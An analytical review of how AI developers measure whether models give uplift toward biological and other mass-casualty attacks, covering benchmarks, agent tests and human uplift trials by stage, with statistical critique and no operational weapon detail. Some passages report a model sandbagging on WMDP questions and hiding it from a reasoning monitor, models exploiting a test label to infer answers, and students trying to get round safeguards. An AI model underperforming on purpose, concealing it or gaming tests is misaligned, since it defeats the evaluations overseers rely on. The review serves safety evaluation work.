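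The pilot used an openly available model that Ackerman and colleagues did not name. To get as many answers as possible to rate, they took steps to reduce refusals, and the model refused only about 8% of the prompts. On scales from 0 to 10, its answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. About 88% of the answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, but only 42% scored that high for completeness. Ten per cent scored at least 6 on all three measures, and 1% scored at least 8 on all three. The team concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ or A−, depending on the threshold.

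The gap between accuracy and completeness is the most informative result, because a test that marked only correctness would have made the model look much more useful to an attacker than it was. The overall grade is less informative. A model can keep its A even if up to a fifth of its answers cross the lower hazard threshold. The grade also averages over all the prompts, although the team built the hierarchy because a few good answers on one task may matter more than the average. The pilot reports results for the nine categories but not for the 117 tasks, so we can't tell whether the model gave complete help with any single task.

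On weaponisation, 16% of answers reached 6 on all three measures, compared with 8% on acquisition and none on operational security. Ackerman and colleagues see no drastic differences between categories, but some categories are too small to tell. The reported percentages are consistent with totals of only 29 answers on operational security and 18 on attack enhancement, where a single answer shifts the result by more than 5 percentage points.

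Several of the pilot's figures also need correcting before anyone reuses them:

- The team reports 942 rated answers, but says that 124 answers, or 10.1%, passed the lower threshold on a combined risk score. That implies about 1,230 answers.
- On a looser measure, an answer counts if it is either hazardous or both accurate and complete. One table gives 48% overall, while another gives between 76% and 94% for every category. An overall figure can't be lower than every category's figure.
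- The printed formula for the combined score multiplies hazard × 5 by accuracy × completeness ÷ 2. With the average ratings, this gives about 300, although the reported average is 33. Adding the two parts gives about 35, so the multiplication sign is probably a mistake.

None of this undermines the way the team wrote and filtered the questions, but it weakens the pilot as evidence about the model.

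### What each kind of test can show

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark and to repeat on every new model. They show whether a model can recognise a right answer, but an attacker has no list of options to choose from. A model that guesses among four options will also get about a quarter right. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the non-profit SecureBio, makes guessing harder by giving between four and ten statements per question and requiring the model to select every true one and no false ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces a developer's description of VCT as a test of practical laboratory skills in virology, but VCT tests what a model knows about those skills.

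The same developer uses BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in an altered laboratory protocol. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also covers this benchmark.

A low score on multiple-choice questions may mean that a model is hiding what it knows. In tests reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI told its flagship model to do badly on the WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. These results show that the model can conceal knowledge on request, but not how often a model would do so unprompted.

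Written answers show whether a model can produce an explanation and how much it leaves out. OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a set about errors in common published protocols, to short-answer questions because these are harder and more realistic. It also built TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used and wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each. The procedures are not available online, so a model can't just recall them.

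GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA, below OpenAI's expert benchmark of 54%, but 48% on TroubleshootingBench, above the expert benchmark of 36%. Both tests concern laboratory troubleshooting, but different experts set the two benchmarks. An evaluator's conclusion about whether the model troubleshoots better than experts could therefore depend on which test they ran.

In an agent test, the model does the work with software, and the evaluator checks the product. This is the most direct evidence for work done on a computer, such as design, but the test environment can reveal answers. OpenAI retired one protein test partly because some interim versions of its model used a label in the test's software to work out how many options were correct. It retired another because the test scored DNA designs with a second AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the model being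 tested had learned to imitate the second model's mistakes.

Knowing how to do a step is closer to doing it in some stages than in others. A language model can do much of ideation and design by itself, but it can only explain how to grow or formulate an agent, which a person or a laboratory robot then has to do. A 70% score on an agent test of design therefore reflects the real work much more closely than a 70% score on questions about production. Treating the two scores as equivalent would exaggerate how much a model helps with physical work.

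### Which stages have tests

Few of these tests follow a list of stages, so assigning them to stages takes some judgement. For example, the table below puts troubleshooting under making and growing an agent. Other tests are hard to place because developers say so little about them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and specific steps of weaponisation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that readers can't tell which subtasks the set includes or whether it tests more than factual knowledge. Publishing one sample question with its answer would help and would keep the rest private.

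| Part of the attack | Tests | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the weapon and target | B3, WMDP, OpenAI's five-stage set | Knowledge and planning, mostly in writing |
| Designing the agent | OpenAI's prediction tests, SecureBio's agent tests | Work on a computer, usually with harmless proxies |
| Acquisition | B3, WMDP in part, OpenAI's five-stage set, SecureBio's test on DNA screening | Mostly written answers |
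| Making and growing the agent | VCT, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, BioLP-bench, B3, WMDP | Many questions on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting |
| Formulation and weaponisation | B3, OpenAI's five-stage set, Anthropic's private questions | Few tests, with little public detail |
| Release | B3, OpenAI's five-stage set, WMDP in part | Few tests, with little public detail |
| Secrecy and security | B3 | Very few questions |

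The stage of making and growing an agent has by far the most tests. It involves ordinary laboratory skills, so evaluators can write questions about it without describing a weapon. OpenAI also cites its suspicion that practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. Concentrating on this stage makes sense if it is right, but a developer that mainly tests the suspected bottleneck is less likely to notice if it has chosen the wrong one.

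Few tests cover formulation and release, largely because the questions are hazardous. WMDP leaves out some release material for the same reason. B3 covers both stages, with 113 of its 1,361 queries on weaponisation and 171 on delivery and execution, compared with 279 on acquisition and 268 on production. But Ackerman and colleagues removed the details of weaponisation and every later category from the public version of the schema, so outsiders are least able to check B3's coverage of the stages where other tests are scarcest. Attack enhancement has 30 queries and operational security has 95, after the team set aside its general questions about terrorism.

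Few tests used to cover the design stage, but more do now. OpenAI uses four to judge whether a model could help experts create new threats. They ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses, and three use unpublished data. GPT-6 Astra missed OpenAI's preliminary threshold on all four. The tests are only proxies for the ability to help experts, and OpenAI says it expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

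### OpenAI's five-stage questions since 2024

In OpenAI's 2024 trial, people wrote long answers to one task per stage, and the company published a score for each stage. By September 2026, OpenAI was running four tests for its High threshold in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Only one, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, covered all five stages. OpenAI had built it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The other three were VCT, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

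The system card gives one score for all 60 questions, so readers can no longer see which stage a model helps with. Even with a breakdown, if each stage had 12 questions, a single question would change a stage's score by more than 8 percentage points.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. The expert benchmark is 80%, the score obtained by choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises the model's score to 90%. OpenAI publishes this figure as a cautious upper limit, since a model may refuse a question it could have answered.

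A later release shows how much refusals affect the score. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights (learned parameters) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer biology questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3%. Because the weights are the same, Astra's 63.3% understated how many questions it could answer correctly. The adjusted score fell from 90% to 85%, which suggests that the upper limit was slightly too high, although the difference is only three questions.

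Refusals would distort stage-by-stage results even more if they clustered in the stages with the most alarming questions. A model might then score badly on release because it refused and badly on formulation because it didn't know the answers, and a single total would not show the difference.

A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates a better model from a worse one. OpenAI suggested in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that the five-stage set might be saturated, and in September it said it was considering retiring the set. The unadjusted score of 63.3% doesn't look like saturation, so the case for saturation depends on the adjusted score. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed the set on 30 October, apparently under the name "Biorisk knowledge".

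OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, notes that results on the High-level biology tests slipped slightly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. When tests are near their ceiling, small drops like these are weak evidence that a model has become less capable.

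Small differences in how evaluators run a test can also affect scores. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's scores for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search on that test and the models it was compared with had not.

### When one agent crosses several stages

Most of the question sets above test a model on one task at a time. In its July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, the Frontier Model Forum argues that testing general models and biological tools separately can miss abilities that appear only when an agent combines them. An agent may choose a suitable tool, prepare its input, interpret the output and pass it to the next tool, which normally takes expertise in both biology and computing. The Forum expects that agents will soon coordinate several advanced tools across whole workflows. It recommends testing agents and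 tools together, including how well they improve a result over repeated attempts.

The Forum describes this problem in workflows, but it also arises in threat chains. Suppose an agent designs a harmless protein, converts the design into an order for a laboratory, reads the test results and revises the design. That work covers the design, acquisition and build stages on the Forum's list. Testing each stage separately would give the agent a correct starting point each time, so evaluators wouldn't see whether it carries its own mistakes forward, or whether it notices that a design can't be made and goes back to change it.

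Isolated tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well an agent performs the tasks in sequence. Suppose an agent completes each of two tasks in 80% of trials when it starts from correct material. If the failures are independent, it should complete both in 64% of joint trials. A joint result of 40% would mean that the agent often fails in carrying its work from one task to the next, while 75% would suggest that it catches and repairs some of its earlier errors. An evaluator has to run the tasks both separately and together to detect these effects. The joint run also tests planning and coordination, which span the stages and which the Forum thinks agents could make easier for attackers.

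One design principle of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for biological agents, is that tasks should correspond to steps on one pathway to harm, so that evaluators can judge the whole pathway. This conflicts with OpenAI's earlier precaution of using a different agent for each task. Using harmless stand-ins reduces the conflict, because a complete workflow for a harmless organism is not a plan for a weapon. But it also brings back Ackerman and colleagues' objection that a model may know more or less about the dangerous agent than about its stand-in.

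B3 doesn't address any of this. Ackerman and colleagues say that it leaves out language models connected to biological tools or automated laboratories, and that later versions will have to cover agents. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticizes their framework as "primarily task-centric", which is fair because it links each prompt to a task but has no test in which the result of one task becomes the starting point for another.

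Newer agent tests cover longer stretches of work. The Forum worries that agents could rebuild restricted biological tools from published papers, and SecureBio tests something close to this by having agents try to reproduce biological AI models from the papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but each requires an agent to read, plan, write code and check its results.

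Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research that is closer to laboratory work. It measures how much of a simulated workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can complete by itself, from modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms to designing checks on whether the changes worked. This covers hand-offs between steps that separate questions would miss. But a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of, and much of the tacit knowledge in laboratory work consists of noticing problems nobody wrote down.

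## Running trials with people: scores by stage and for the whole plan

A question set measures what a model can produce by itself. Measuring uplift directly requires a controlled study that compares people who have the model with people who don't. OpenAI chose this method in 2024 because a person can reword a question, correct a mistake and ask a follow-up, so a fixed set of prompts may understate how useful a model is. A trial also captures what happens when people ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or ignore the model.

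Except in a few wet-lab trials, participants in the published studies only write answers or plans, and experts judge whether these would work. The trials differ most in what the experts grade. In OpenAI's trials, they graded a separate task for each stage. In RAND's and most of Anthropic's, they graded whole plans, and in Amazon's they did both.

### OpenAI's trial of separate tasks

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students. It randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The internet-only participants could be disqualified for using any generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines. Everyone was given five tasks, one for each stage, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median time was about three hours, and two of the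 100 people did not finish.

Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 on three measures: accuracy (including the key steps), completeness (including the tacit details needed to carry them out) and innovation (finding new approaches). The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty. A specialist from Gryphon Scientific marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, a second specialist confirmed the marks, and an AI grader checked them again. Confirming marks can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how much two experts would have differed if they had scored the answers independently.

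Experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy and 0.82 in completeness, while students gained 0.25 and 0.41. Innovation scores were low in every group, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time or made the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant, which would mean that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

The experts may have gained more from GPT-4 than the students because they knew more biology, or because they had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. A rough automated count found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'.

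The completeness gains are also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they may partly reflect how much people wrote down. Language models write long, detailed answers, whereas someone searching the internet may find a detail, consider it important and still not record it. Participants who had GPT-4 but never used it biased the gains downward. OpenAI kept them in the results because a real attacker might also dismiss the model.

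### Results by stage

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on almost every task in both groups. The clearest results by stage were for magnification and formulation, where students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline. Even this is weak evidence, because the students were more experienced than expected, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

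Ideation was also the only task on which more than a handful of people scored 9 or 10. If many people can nearly complete a task, a model has less room to improve their scores, so a small gain on ideation wouldn't show that the model is bad at it.

An average can also hide one person who gets almost everything right, and that person may be more dangerous than five who improve from 3 to 4. OpenAI therefore counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. Only a 10 meant that the person had completed the task, but OpenAI judged that scores close to 10 also deserved concern. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with the model than without it, though again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI then counted how many of the five tasks each person scored at least 8 on. For experts, the increase in this total was moderately large but also not statistically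 significant.

All these accuracy scores depended on OpenAI's rule that missing a preliminary step forfeits the marks for later ones. Suppose a task has five equally weighted steps and each relies on the one before. Someone who misses the first step and gets the other four right would earn 80% of the marks under ordinary marking, but none under OpenAI's rule. Because one mistake can lose someone nearly all the marks, the rule spreads the scores out, which makes it harder to detect a real difference between groups.

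The rule applied only within a task. Each stage concerned a different agent, so the formulation task did not continue from what the participant had planned to grow in the magnification task. The trial therefore could not detect a choice at one stage that would ruin a later one, and the five scores cannot be multiplied to give one person's chance of completing an attack.

### RAND's trial of whole plans

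In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND instead compared the viability of finished plans. Teams planned a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues, who summarise the study, report 15 teams in all and a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

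This result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Each team produced one plan, so the trial had 15 results however many people took part. Even if the teams had been split as evenly as possible between two conditions, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 1.4 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. With 25 people in each group, OpenAI could have detected a difference half that size in a single test.

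OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift, while RAND, according to OpenAI's summary, concluded that language models did not yet increase access to information. OpenAI suggests that its unrestricted model, larger sample, shorter tasks, different marking and use of individuals instead of teams may explain the disagreement. But neither trial found a statistically significant effect from access to a model, so their results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

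### Amazon's trial: creating a plan and revising one

Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. Under their method, the Threshold Exceedance Criteria, the evaluator writes down before the trial who counts as a non-expert, which stages the attack includes and how large an improvement counts as material uplift. This makes it harder to choose a convenient definition after seeing the results.

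Participants in the chemical and biological trials needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. The radiological trial had similar limits and required a course that touched on radiation. The nuclear trial had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. More than 7,000 people received invitations, over 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable plans.

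Gupta and colleagues excluded people below the minimum because they could not act on a model's advice, and people above the maximum because, in their view, such people could plan or carry out an attack without it. The second reason is doubtful, because a completed biology degree doesn't teach someone how to build a weapon, and the experts in OpenAI's trial gained at least as much from GPT-4 as the students did. The limits suit a company that has promised to watch for models that help novices, but they exclude people who may be closer to being able to carry out an attack.

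The organisers divided participants in each domain into three groups. One group planned an attack with a conventional search engine on the first day, which lasted six hours, and revised the plan with the model on the second, which lasted four. Another group planned with the search engine and didn't return for the second day. The third group had the model from the start.

This arrangement gives estimates of two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the help a model gives in creating a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues measured it by comparing the plans of people who had the model from the start with everyone else's first-day plans. Revisionist uplift is the help a model gives in improving an existing plan. They measured it by comparing the returning participants' second-day plans with their own first-day plans.

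The second comparison can't separate the model's help from the effect of extra time. The returning participants had four more hours as well as the model, and almost anyone can improve a plan with that much time and a fresh look. Nobody revised a plan without the model, but inviting the search-engine group back for a second day would have provided that comparison. The comparison for creating plans doesn't have this problem, since everyone worked for six hours.

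### How Amazon's graders scored the plans

Technical experts rated every stage of each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, the military, intelligence or policing, estimated how likely the authorities were to stop the plot at each stage and how likely the attacker was to manage the non-scientific work. Both groups then rated how likely the whole plan was to deliver the weapon and to cause the intended mass casualties. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and another expert joined when two scores were far apart. The graders did not know which plans were made with the model.

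Their instructions dealt with two problems in OpenAI's trial. Graders had to judge each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded, so the stage ratings are conditional probabilities for a single plan, whereas OpenAI's marks came from five separate problems. Graders also could not penalise a plan for short bullet points if they were fairly sure its writer could have supplied the detail. This reduces the advantage that a model's long-windedness gave participants on OpenAI's completeness scale.

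Gupta and colleagues counted a measure as showing material uplift only if it met two conditions, both for creating a plan and for revising one. The difference had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it had to equal at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10 or 10 percentage points on a likelihood. For comparison, OpenAI's 0.88-point gain for experts would fall just short of the 10% threshold, which is 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

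### Amazon's results by domain

The table gives the group sizes and main results. The likelihoods are for plans written or revised with the model. They are averaged separately for each of the two types of expert, and the table shows the lower average. The figure in brackets is the level Gupta and colleagues set in advance as a sign that the model made success reliable enough to worry about.

| Domain | People who revised with the model / had only search / had the model from the start | Material uplift | Plans rated expert-level | Likelihood of delivery | Likelihood of mass casualties |
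|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 45 / 44 / 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not rated |

The groups add up to 531 people, four more than the total in the text, but the difference is too small to affect the results.

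Gupta and colleagues describe the material uplift in the radiological domain as slightly above the threshold. The model improved technical scores when people used it to create plans. Technical experts gave these plans a 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans that people had started without the model and then revised. The revised plans may have scored lower because people kept the structure of a weak first plan. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and in repeat tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

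In the chemical domain, the model improved operational scores when people revised their plans, but not by enough to meet the full standard for material uplift. Technical scores did not show uplift. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. In at least one domain, the results for creating plans and revising them were significant in opposite directions, so a trial that tested only one could have been misleading.

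The rule about 10% of the range works poorly for the whole-plan ratings. In the biological domain, technical experts gave plans made with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if they had given the other plans no chance, the difference of 7 percentage points would not have counted. A model could triple an attacker's chance of success from 3% to 9%, and that increase would not count either. For rare events, an evaluator should also consider the ratio between the two likelihoods, although ratios of very small numbers are unstable.

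The levels in brackets need similar care. Gupta and colleagues took most of them from a database of past plots. Attackers used an agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%) but in only 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%), so the radiological plans had a much lower level to exceed. The chemical plans, at 11%, would have exceeded the radiological level for delivery. These levels were also applied only to plans made with the model. Plans made with a search engine might have exceeded some of them too, in which case exceeding them would not be evidence of uplift.

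There is also reason to doubt the absolute likelihoods. Technical experts gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivery and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that almost every release would cause at least 100 casualties. In the database, 11 of the 214 chemical releases did so, or about 5%. The gap may be partly because Amazon's scenario deliberately targeted a large public event. The experts also disagreed widely about the biological plans. Technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and operational experts put it at 19.6%. Comparisons between groups of participants are more trustworthy than either figure, because a grader who is too generous to one group will probably be too generous to the other.

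### Anthropic's trials and critical failures

Anthropic has mostly graded whole plans, counting the errors that would ruin them. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that the groups had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

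Gupta and colleagues report scores 2.53 times the internet-only score with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because a gain of about 2.5 times could mean a rise from 10% to 25% of the marks, which would still leave the plan hopeless, or from 36% to 90%.

The most detailed figures come from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme with 18 critical-failure gates, which are requirements where missing any one would guarantee failure.

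The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. The 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and 10 people in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five runs where it worked alone as an agent. People with Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol. The best had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four.

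Anthropic had said that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol notable. That is one-tenth of the 18 gates, but its practical meaning isn't obvious, because a single critical failure ruins a protocol. If all the gates were equally hard and people failed them independently, fewer than 1% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 4.3, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. But someone who misunderstands one step probably gets related steps wrong too, so failures cluster and more protocols could be free of them at the same average. Publishing the share of protocols with no critical failures alongside the average would remove the need for such estimates.

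The comparison between Claude models is less certain than the comparison with the internet. People using Opus 4.6 had one more critical failure on average than people using the older Opus 4.5, but they had three days in which to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. With ten people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

These results also weaken Amazon's reason for excluding trained people. Anthropic's participants had far more biological training than Amazon allowed, yet their protocols still contained several errors that would have ruined the work. Their general education in biology had not given them the specialised knowledge the task required, so a model could still help them a lot.

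### Trials that ask people how much the model helped

In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to use Mythos Preview to write a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. All ten had the model, so graders had to judge from each plan how much the model had contributed. Anthropic reports that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Graders found that the model sometimes elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. A test of separate stages could easily miss this kind of error.

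Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, with five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the most help with delivery and dissemination, and the least with acquisition and production. All five teams chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

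The teams' own reports on each stage are a useful lead, but they measure only how helpful the model seemed. People may overrate help in subjects where they can't spot mistakes. Anthropic records that one expert who tested Mythos Preview raised this concern after several testers said the model helped most where the user knew least. Independent grades for each stage would show whether the plans were actually better on delivery than on production.

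Anthropic also ran a chemical trial with seven PhD chemists who had Mythos 5 and three who had only the internet. It describes the uplift as significant and says most participants' results clustered at a moderate level. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak or strong participant could greatly change the model's apparent benefit.

As of September 2026, the human-run tests in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 were red-team exercises and a harmless planning exercise. None was scored by critical failures. In the planning exercise, Anthropic asked five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist.

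When Anthropic ran the exercise with Mythos 5 and six biologists, two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team. Both exercises were small and the order changed between them, so neither ranking should be given much weight. Everyone in both exercises also had the model. Anthropic would need to know how large the gap between specialists and non-specialists is on this task without the model to show that the model closed it.

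### What each way of scoring can miss

Unlike stage scores, a whole-plan score doesn't show which stages a model helped with. It could rise because of better production, better secrecy or a more sensible choice of target, and the developer would have to read the plans to find out which.

But a plan can score well at most stages and still contain a fatal error. Suppose one plan scores 9 at four stages and 2 at the fifth, while another scores 7 at all five. The first plan has the higher average, 7.6 against 7, although it probably fails at the fifth stage. The Mythos 5 teams' results were similar, with moderate to high uplift reported at most stages but critical gaps in every plan.

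Errors can also arise between stages. A plan might describe a sound method of production and a sound method of release that don't work together. Amazon's graders were told to assume that earlier stages had succeeded, so they could give high marks to both. They would have to recognise the mismatch when rating the whole plan. This is one reason for Gupta and colleagues to collect both kinds of score, even though the stage ratings alone would be enough to calculate a probability.

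Whole-plan scores have the opposite weakness, because they can miss progress when nearly every plan fails. If graders give almost all plans a very low chance of success, a model can remove several serious errors without changing the result. In the virology trial, nobody produced a complete protocol with either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, so the two models were equal on that measure, but people using Mythos Preview had noticeably fewer critical failures. A developer that waited for the first complete protocol would have had no warning that results were improving.

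Counting critical failures therefore combines some advantages of both methods, because each failure would break the chain and occurs at a particular step. An evaluator could record the stage of every failure and report, for example, that the model removed most failures in production but few in acquisition. Anthropic published the average for the whole protocol, which shows progress towards a working plan but not where the remaining obstacles are. A breakdown by stage would not reveal any answers if the stages were broad enough.

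This method still depends on the experts who write the list of critical failures. If they leave out a necessary step, a plan without that step looks complete. If they treat one successful approach as the only one, a sound alternative looks like a failure. Asking graders for an overall judgement as well would help catch both mistakes.

### The cost of making many comparisons

OpenAI tested five measures at five stages in two groups of people, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had made no difference, each comparison would still have had a 5% chance of looking significant. With 50 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 92%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.1%.

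This correction makes real effects much harder to detect. Suppose a model raises scores at one stage by 0.7 standard deviations, or 1.4 points if the standard deviation is 2. With 25 people in each group, a single test would detect the gain about 80% of the time. After correction for 50 comparisons, that would fall to about 23%. To return to 80%, the evaluator would need about 65 people in each group.

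In a footnote, OpenAI says that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. This is partly because the standard for significance is less demanding without the correction. A total over five tasks also averages out some of the luck in each one, so it is a steadier measure than the score for any single stage. The same answers can therefore lead to a finding of uplift or no finding, depending on whether the analyst makes one comparison or 50. For the result to be credible, the analyst has to choose the comparisons before seeing the data.

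Small trials also can't reliably show which stage a model helps with most. Suppose a model improves every one of five stages by exactly half a point, scores at each stage have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each group has 25 people. If the errors at each stage are independent, the largest measured gain will average about 1.2 points, and the stage with the smallest will show a slight loss on average. An evaluator could easily try to explain a difference between stages that doesn't exist. This is another reason for caution about the results for magnification and formulation in OpenAI's trial.

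Amazon's trial had many more participants, but it also made more comparisons. In the biological domain, five measures at each of five stages plus four ratings of the whole plan make 29 comparisons. Counting creation and revision separately doubles that to 58, and the four domains together have about 200. For creating biological plans, 49 people had the model and 90 did not. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, groups of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. If the correction covers 29 comparisons, the difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

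Gupta and colleagues then made the standard stricter by requiring the same measure to show uplift in both creating and revising plans. This reduces false alarms, but less than two separate trials would, because one group's first-day plans serve as the baseline for both comparisons. If those plans happened to be unusually poor, the model would seem more helpful for both activities. Under this requirement, a model that helps people create plans but does little for people who already have one doesn't count as providing material uplift. Because the trial can miss such effects, the lack of confirmed uplift in three domains is weaker evidence of safety than the uplift found in the radiological domain is evidence of risk.

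Anthropic's chemical trial was too small to support many separate comparisons. Seven people had the model and three did not, so there are 120 ways to divide the ten ranks between the groups. Even if everyone with the model outscored everyone without it, a one-sided rank test would give a p-value of 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. After a Bonferroni correction for seven or more comparisons, no result could be significant at the 5% level, however much the model helped. Grading several stages separately would quickly bring the number of comparisons to seven.

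OpenAI argues that standard significance tests suit this work poorly. They are designed mainly to prevent false positives, but a warning system that misses a dangerous model could do far more harm than one that prompts unnecessary checks. A developer could choose a single main measure in advance, such as total critical failures, and publish the stage results as estimates with margins of error. It could then investigate a large but uncertain gain at one stage without claiming to have proved it.

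Larger trials would help with all these problems, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* encourages Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with people. But increasing OpenAI's groups from 25 people to 65 would raise the total from 100 participants to 260, all of whom would spend hours studying how to make biological weapons. Whole-plan trials are riskier still, because each participant has to work through a single attack from one stage to the next, as 527 people did for Amazon. These trials can't reduce the risk by using a different agent for each stage.

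## Finding the stage that holds an attacker back

The limiting stage is the one that most lowers an attacker's overall chance of success. Evaluators need to find it because the same help matters more at some stages than at others. If 95% of attackers would pass a stage without help, perfect advice on it could raise their overall success rate by only about a twentieth. If only 5% would pass, perfect advice could multiply that rate by up to 20. A large gain in ideation may therefore matter less than a small gain in production if most attackers fail at production.

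The hardest stage depends on the attacker. A novice may never get a culture to grow, while a trained biologist with the same plan may have more trouble obtaining the agent or keeping the work secret. The hardest stage also changes as models improve, because once a model makes one stage easier, another may become the hardest. It may also be a stage that a model can do little to help with, such as paying for equipment. An evaluator therefore has to estimate both how often people fail at a stage without a model and how many of those failures a model could prevent.

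### Evidence from history, experts and trials

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 50 experts, attributes the failure of most past attack attempts by non-state actors to the complexity of acquiring, growing, scaling up and weaponising pathogens. Those steps make up most of the technical chain, so an evaluator can't determine from this explanation which stage matters most.

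Counting failures by stage would help, but the count is easy to misread. Suppose 100 plotters set out, 60 fail at acquisition, and 30 of the remaining 40 fail at production. Acquisition stopped twice as many people, but production was the harder stage, because 75% of those who reached it failed. It may be harder still for the average plotter, since the people who got that far were probably more capable than the rest. Arrests also complicate the count, because if the police catch someone buying materials, we don't learn whether that person could have used them.

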